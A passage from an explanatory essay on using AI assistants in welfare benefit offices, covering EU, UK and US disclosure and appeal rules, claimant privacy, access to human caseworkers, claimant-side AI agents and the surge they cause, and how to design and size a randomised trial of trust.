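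People who learned the campaign's purpose by seeing its instructions found its methods less acceptable and wanted stronger penalties for it. A benefit office might fear the same reaction, but the campaign's instructions were unusually damning, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could not separate the effect of the order to conceal from the effect of the other instructions. An office that instructs its assistant to answer accurately and mention the right to appeal has much less to lose by publishing those instructions. Managers should change any instructions they would be embarrassed to show claimants.

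A disclosure can also be false, or so familiar that nobody reads it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that disclosures of purpose should be binding and open to audit. These safeguards matter most for people who already expect the institution to lie.

EU law mainly requires the kind of label that made no difference. Since 2 August 2026, companies and public bodies that provide chatbots in the EU have had to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The European Commission (2026) lists public-service chatbots among the systems covered in its guidelines, and warns that calling a system an "assistant" is too vague.

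The guidelines go further for AI agents, which carry out tasks such as making bookings or managing correspondence. Developers must design these agents to disclose on whose behalf they act. An office could follow the same rule for a chatbot that only answers questions.

Police chatbots that let the public report crimes must also identify themselves as AI. But systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime are exempt, and the European Commission gives an undercover AI agent as an example. Someone who fears the police and knows about the exemption may wonder which kind of system they are talking to. A police force could help by stating publicly that it never uses its reporting chatbot for covert work.

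### Who sees the conversation

Jo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens*, interviewed ten Americans who had dealt with SNAP and been rejected at least once. Each tried a chatbot built on GPT-4o and a manual of the programme's rules. One participant expected to feel "watched less" with an AI and freer to ask questions. Another would not have given it a case number without first phoning to ask if that was safe, but regularly emailed the same kind of information to caseworkers.

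These two reactions suggest separating advice from evidence. Claimants could ask questions without logging in, and the office would delete the conversation afterwards. When they were ready to claim, the assistant would show them exactly what would go on file and add it only after they agreed. The claimant with a bad back who sometimes carries shopping upstairs could find out how the rules treat good days before describing them to an assessor.

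An office might worry that an anonymous assistant would help people tailor their answers, but a welfare adviser at a charity gives the same help, and claimants would still have to tell the truth on the form. A more serious difficulty is that an anonymous assistant can't look up a late payment, so people would have to identify themselves for some of the help they most want.

The evidence for this arrangement is indirect. In studies, soldiers reported more symptoms on anonymous forms, but those studies did not involve a benefit office or a chatbot. The office can't promise complete secrecy, because it may have to act if someone's life is in danger or a court demands records. If it explains these exceptions only after a claimant has spoken, its privacy promise will do more harm than no promise. The most distrustful claimants may not believe the promise unless someone outside the office checks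 that the office deletes the conversations.

### A quick route to a person

Letting people reach a human addresses both the worry that the office doesn't care and the worry that a machine will miss what is unusual about a case. One participant in Jo and colleagues' study thought an AI could collect facts such as income and address, but wanted a human for the interview because of "individual circumstances".

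Another participant said that a caseworker had falsely recorded an income of tens of thousands of dollars. This person thought an AI would be neutral, but still preferred to get information from caseworkers because of their experience. If someone like this asks the AI for a person, they need to reach a different caseworker from the one they had trouble with.

The person also has to be able to act on the problem, which staff on New York's live chat often could not do, and the wait has to be short. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) treats access to SNAP as a queueing problem in which a self-service channel changes how much work reaches staff. A simple version of that idea shows how an assistant could shorten or lengthen the wait.

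Suppose one caseworker can handle an average of 10 calls an hour and gets 9. If calls arrive at random and vary in length in the way that basic queueing theory assumes, the average wait is:

calls per hour ÷ (capacity × spare capacity) = 9 ÷ (10 × 1) = 0.9 hours, or 54 minutes.

If an assistant resolves a third of the calls, 6 an hour remain, and the wait falls to 6 ÷ (10 × 4) = 0.15 hours, or 9 minutes. But if the office then gives the caseworker other duties that cut capacity by a third, the wait rises to 6 ÷ (6.67 × 0.67) hours, or about 81 minutes, which is longer than it was without the assistant. The real wait could be even longer, because the assistant will have resolved the easy calls and left the long ones.

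An office that promises people they can quickly reach a staff member has to protect the staff time needed to keep that promise. It could publish how long people wait after asking for someone and how many give up before reaching anyone.

### Explanations, appeals and the law

Appeals protect people from wrong decisions, even though offering one did little to make participants in Dong and colleagues' study accept AI. Appeals work badly if people don't know what to appeal against. Participants in Jo and colleagues' study described rejection letters so vague that applicants reapplied without knowing what had gone wrong. The participants wanted a chatbot that could find the problem, point to the regulation and help with the appeal.

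An office's own assistant could check the office's letters for mistakes, but the office has little incentive to make it good at finding them. Outside testers could give the assistant letters containing known errors and count how often it spots them. The office could also keep paying an existing claimant until it has decided the appeal, so that the claimant can still pay rent while waiting.

Legal rights to explanation and review are uneven, and some have not started. The main duties relevant to an AI intermediary are:

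| Where | What it covers | Main duties | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Chatbots | Tell people they are dealing with an AI | August 2026 |
| EU | "High-risk" systems, including those that decide access to essential benefits | Tell people about the AI's part in decisions and, on request, explain the decision | December 2027 |
| UK | Wholly automated decisions with significant effects | Safeguards, including human review | February 2026 |
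| US | "High-impact" AI in federal agencies | Testing, human oversight, appeals and a way to give feedback | April 2026 |

The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI from August 2026, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply. It also includes a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of a decision. That right formally applies already, but it depends on the high-risk classification, so it probably has little force before December 2027. In the meantime, a claimant may have a right under this law to know that a chatbot is an AI, but not that a risk score prompted an investigation.

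Britain used to ban wholly automated significant decisions, with narrow exceptions, but now allows them with safeguards, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The rules cover only decisions that lack "meaningful human involvement", according to the law firm Stevens & Bolton, and Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act’s Reform Pillars* advises organisations to watch for further legislation defining "meaningful". A system like Amsterdam's Smart Check could fall outside the rules because a caseworker did the investigating. An office could also claim to be exempt by having someone approve hundreds of automated refusals a day.

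The American duties come from a memorandum by the White House budget office, OMB. Agencies must stop using high-impact AI that doesn't meet the minimum requirements, according to the National Law Review. When FedScoop asked 28 agencies about the April deadline, some had complied, others had reclassified their systems, and a few seemed to have missed it entirely. The memorandum is addressed to federal agencies, but states run SNAP, so the office handling a person's claim may not have these duties.

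### Who runs it

A claimant who expects the benefit office to use their words against them might talk to an assistant run by someone else. One participant in Jo and colleagues' study would have been more comfortable with a chatbot from a university or food bank than one from the state or federal government. Another looked for a government or nonprofit web address as a sign of safety. People also trusted a local sheriff to use AI more than they trusted the FBI to, so a local operator may help, but that alone doesn't determine whom each claimant will trust.

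Some community organisations already offer AI help with benefits. Nava PBC reports that it tested its chatbot for caseworkers in Los Angeles through a benefits tool managed by Imagine LA, an anti-poverty nonprofit. The Burnes Center's *AI for Impact* (2026) reports that AI tools in local healthcare settings have helped families secure more than $5 million in federal benefits. In a survey, advisers who use the tools said they saved about an hour and a half to two hours per shift. The tools have evidently been useful, but the $5 million total doesn't show how much the families would have received anyway, or whether those who distrusted the state were more willing to take part.

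In both cases, staff mediate between the AI and the family. This may be why the projects work, since a family that trusts its clinic's adviser doesn't need an opinion about the software. It also means the projects aren't evidence that distrustful people will open up to a community-run chatbot without staff to help.

An independent assistant can't tell someone why a payment stopped unless it has access to the office's files. If the office gives it access, claimants may reasonably ask what information the office receives in return. The organisation running the assistant may also depend on the office for funding, and hesitate to tell claimants that the office has made a mistake. A workable compromise is for claimants to authorise the organisation to look up one thing at a time, under a contract that stops the office from seeing their questions.

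### A say for claimants, with the power to refuse

Non-claimants often misjudge what claimants want from AI, so an office needs to ask claimants themselves. Involving them should also help with distrust caused by the office's habit of ignoring them. Dong and colleagues are studying vulnerable groups' views in Denmark, according to the Max Planck Society.

Designers can easily consult the wrong people. Nava had an advisory council of 12 caseworkers, which makes sense for a tool that caseworkers use, but a caseworker may not notice what worries a client. Jo and colleagues refined their chatbot with a policy manager and the head of a nonprofit before showing it to applicants. Those experts could catch mistakes about the rules, but the applicants were the ones who had doubts about being asked for a case number.

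Consultation can also make distrust worse. If claimants spend six evenings explaining why they don't want a fraud score and the office installs one anyway, they learn that it will ignore them even after asking. A panel of claimants therefore needs some power to refuse. The office could agree to get the panel's consent before launching the assistant or extending its job from helping to flagging. It could also let anyone file a claim without the AI, with no added delay.

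There is little direct evidence that such a veto builds trust. The office might choose panel members who will agree with it, or the panel might block a tool that other claimants want, because marginalised groups differ widely in their views of AI. Paying members, choosing them partly by lot from claimants and publishing their reasons would reduce these problems. It makes sense for the veto to be strongest over systems that decide or enforce, since anyone who dislikes a voluntary chatbot can choose not to use it.

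### When the machine works for the claimant

All these measures try to make an institution's AI safe for people who distrust the institution. Claimants could instead use AI agents that work for them. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, set out the burdens that such agents could reduce. These agents could explain the rules, look for benefits their user has missed, fill in forms, track deadlines, and handle the repeated calls that people find humiliating.

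Having an agent that works for the claimant instead of the office matters most before anything reaches the office. Claimants can tell the agent their whole situation, including the facts that frighten them, and then decide what they must declare. They can also have it check a refusal letter for mistakes. In the imaginary South office, 60 of the 100 people wrongly refused never appealed. If agents persuaded 90 of the 100 to appeal, only 10 would go without their money, even if all of them liked the office's assistant.

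The agent helps people rely on an office they distrust, much as a good lawyer does, but it doesn't make the office more trustworthy. They also come to depend on the company that provides the agent, which may hold years of health and income records and can raise its prices or change its terms. Middlemen who submit claims for a share of the proceeds existed long before AI. The best agents cost money, so poorer claimants may end up with worse ones. In Jo and colleagues' study, five of the ten participants accepted the chatbot's answers without wanting to check them. A claimant who does the same with a form filled in by an agent may be the one accused of fraud if the form is wrong.

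Easier claiming is already adding to offices' work. Schmitz and colleagues collected 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions where officials or other credible sources attributed a surge in requests, or in their complexity, to AI. Some German social courts largely blamed AI-generated claims for a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025. In most cases, people seem to have used a language model to write text and handled the rest of the process themselves. The collection can't show how much of each surge AI caused, and some increases began before ChatGPT.

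Part of such a surge may be people claiming what they were always owed. But offices can respond by making it harder to apply, through fees, in-person appointments or limits on the number of requests, and they took measures like these in 14 of the 84 cases. Such measures work quickly and most affect people who are poor or less at ease with computers. A claimant without an agent could face a new obstacle because other people use agents.

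Schmitz and colleagues recommend that governments find out which services are most exposed and use digital identity checks, which can limit requests per person without charging anyone. These checks seem better than fees, although people who fear surveillance may not welcome another one. Offices may also start to suspect honest claimants. Officials in Brazil have introduced AI to detect fake medical certificates made with AI, and such a tool will sometimes flag a real one.

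Under the European Commission's guidelines, an agent that phones a benefit office should disclose that it is an AI and whom it represents. This is fair to the caseworker who picks up, but the office shouldn't be free to put the call at the back of the queue in response.

### A benefits office adds an assistant

Suppose a benefits office wants an assistant that explains the rules and helps people complete a claim, but has no part in deciding it. The office first asks the public to rate the idea from 0 to 100. Non-claimants, who make up 80% of the sample, give it an average of 50. Claimants, the other 20%, give it 44. The overall average is:

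0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 44 = 48.8

Only claimants will use the assistant, so the relevant figure is their average rating of 44, not the overall average of 48.8, which a manager will read as more or less neutral. Even the claimants' average may hide differences among them. It would still be 44 if a quarter of them distrusted the office and rated the idea 26 while the rest rated it 50. Those distrustful claimants, whom the office most needs to hear from, would be 5% of its sample.

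Averages can mislead in the same way after the launch. If the assistant raises trust by 8 points among the three-quarters of claimants who trust the office and lowers it by 10 points among the quarter who don't, average trust rises by 3.5 points. The office would announce a success even though the people who distrusted it now trust it less.

A trial can avoid this by measuring distrust first. An outside research team would survey claimants a few weeks before the launch, because people who fear the office may not answer its questions honestly. The team would then offer the assistant to a random half of the trusting group and a random half of the distrustful group, while everyone else used the staffed phone line as before. The analysis would keep people who refused to use the assistant in their assigned group, because dropping them would remove some of the most distrustful people, as happened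 in the experiment with Ellie.

The size of the trial depends on the smallest effect worth finding. Suppose that is 0.3 standard deviations, which is 6 points if people's trust scores have a standard deviation of 20. By convention, researchers accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, known as 80% power. These choices correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84 in the usual formula:

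people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.3² ≈ 175

So 350 people split into two groups are enough to find out whether the assistant changes trust on average. Finding out whether it affects trusting and distrustful people differently takes more people, because the researchers must subtract one uncertain effect from another. The result depends on four averages instead of two, each with its own error, so the 2 in the formula becomes a 4. To detect a difference of 0.3 between the two effects, the trial needs about 350 people in each of four groups, or 1,400 in all.

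That assumes equal numbers of trusting and distrustful people. If the researchers recruited at random and only 20% were distrustful, they would need about 2,200 people for the same power. It also assumes that everyone answers the final survey. If 30% drop out, the balanced trial has to start with 2,000 people. If distrustful people drop out more often, the researchers should recruit extra people from that group. Detecting a difference half as large would take four times as many people.

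Satisfaction scores would be easy to collect, but they mostly show whether the chat was pleasant. The trial should also measure:

| Outcome | How to measure it | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Completed claims | Share of people who start a claim and submit everything needed | People may submit more claims that later fail |
| Disclosures | Relevant facts that appear in the claim, such as a health condition | People may not have understood who would read them |
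| Requests for a person | How many ask, how many get through and how long they wait | Fewer requests may mean that people gave up |
| Wrongful refusals | Outside experts decide a random sample of claims again, without knowing who used the assistant | Successful appeals miss everyone who didn't appeal |
| Trust in the agency | The same questions six months later, asked separately about its answers and its decisions | Distrustful people may not reply |

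Some of these need their own sample-size calculation. If the office wrongly refuses 10% of valid claims and the assistant might cut that to 6% by catching missing documents, the trial needs about 720 valid claims with the assistant and 720 without. A trial of 1,400 people would be slightly too small for this, and far too small to show whether distrustful claimants benefited as much as others.

The office should run the trial with real claims, because volunteers who only imagine losing a payment don't risk losing one. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of generative AI in deciding benefit cases and concludes that evaluators need to test such tools in context.

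The most useful result would come from comparing claimants' trust with the office's conduct. If distrustful claimants trusted the office's decisions more after six months, that would be a good sign only if wrongful refusals had also fallen. The claimants' panel and the office should agree before the launch that there would be grounds for withdrawing the assistant if trust rose without a fall in wrongful refusals, or if trust clearly fell among distrustful claimants.
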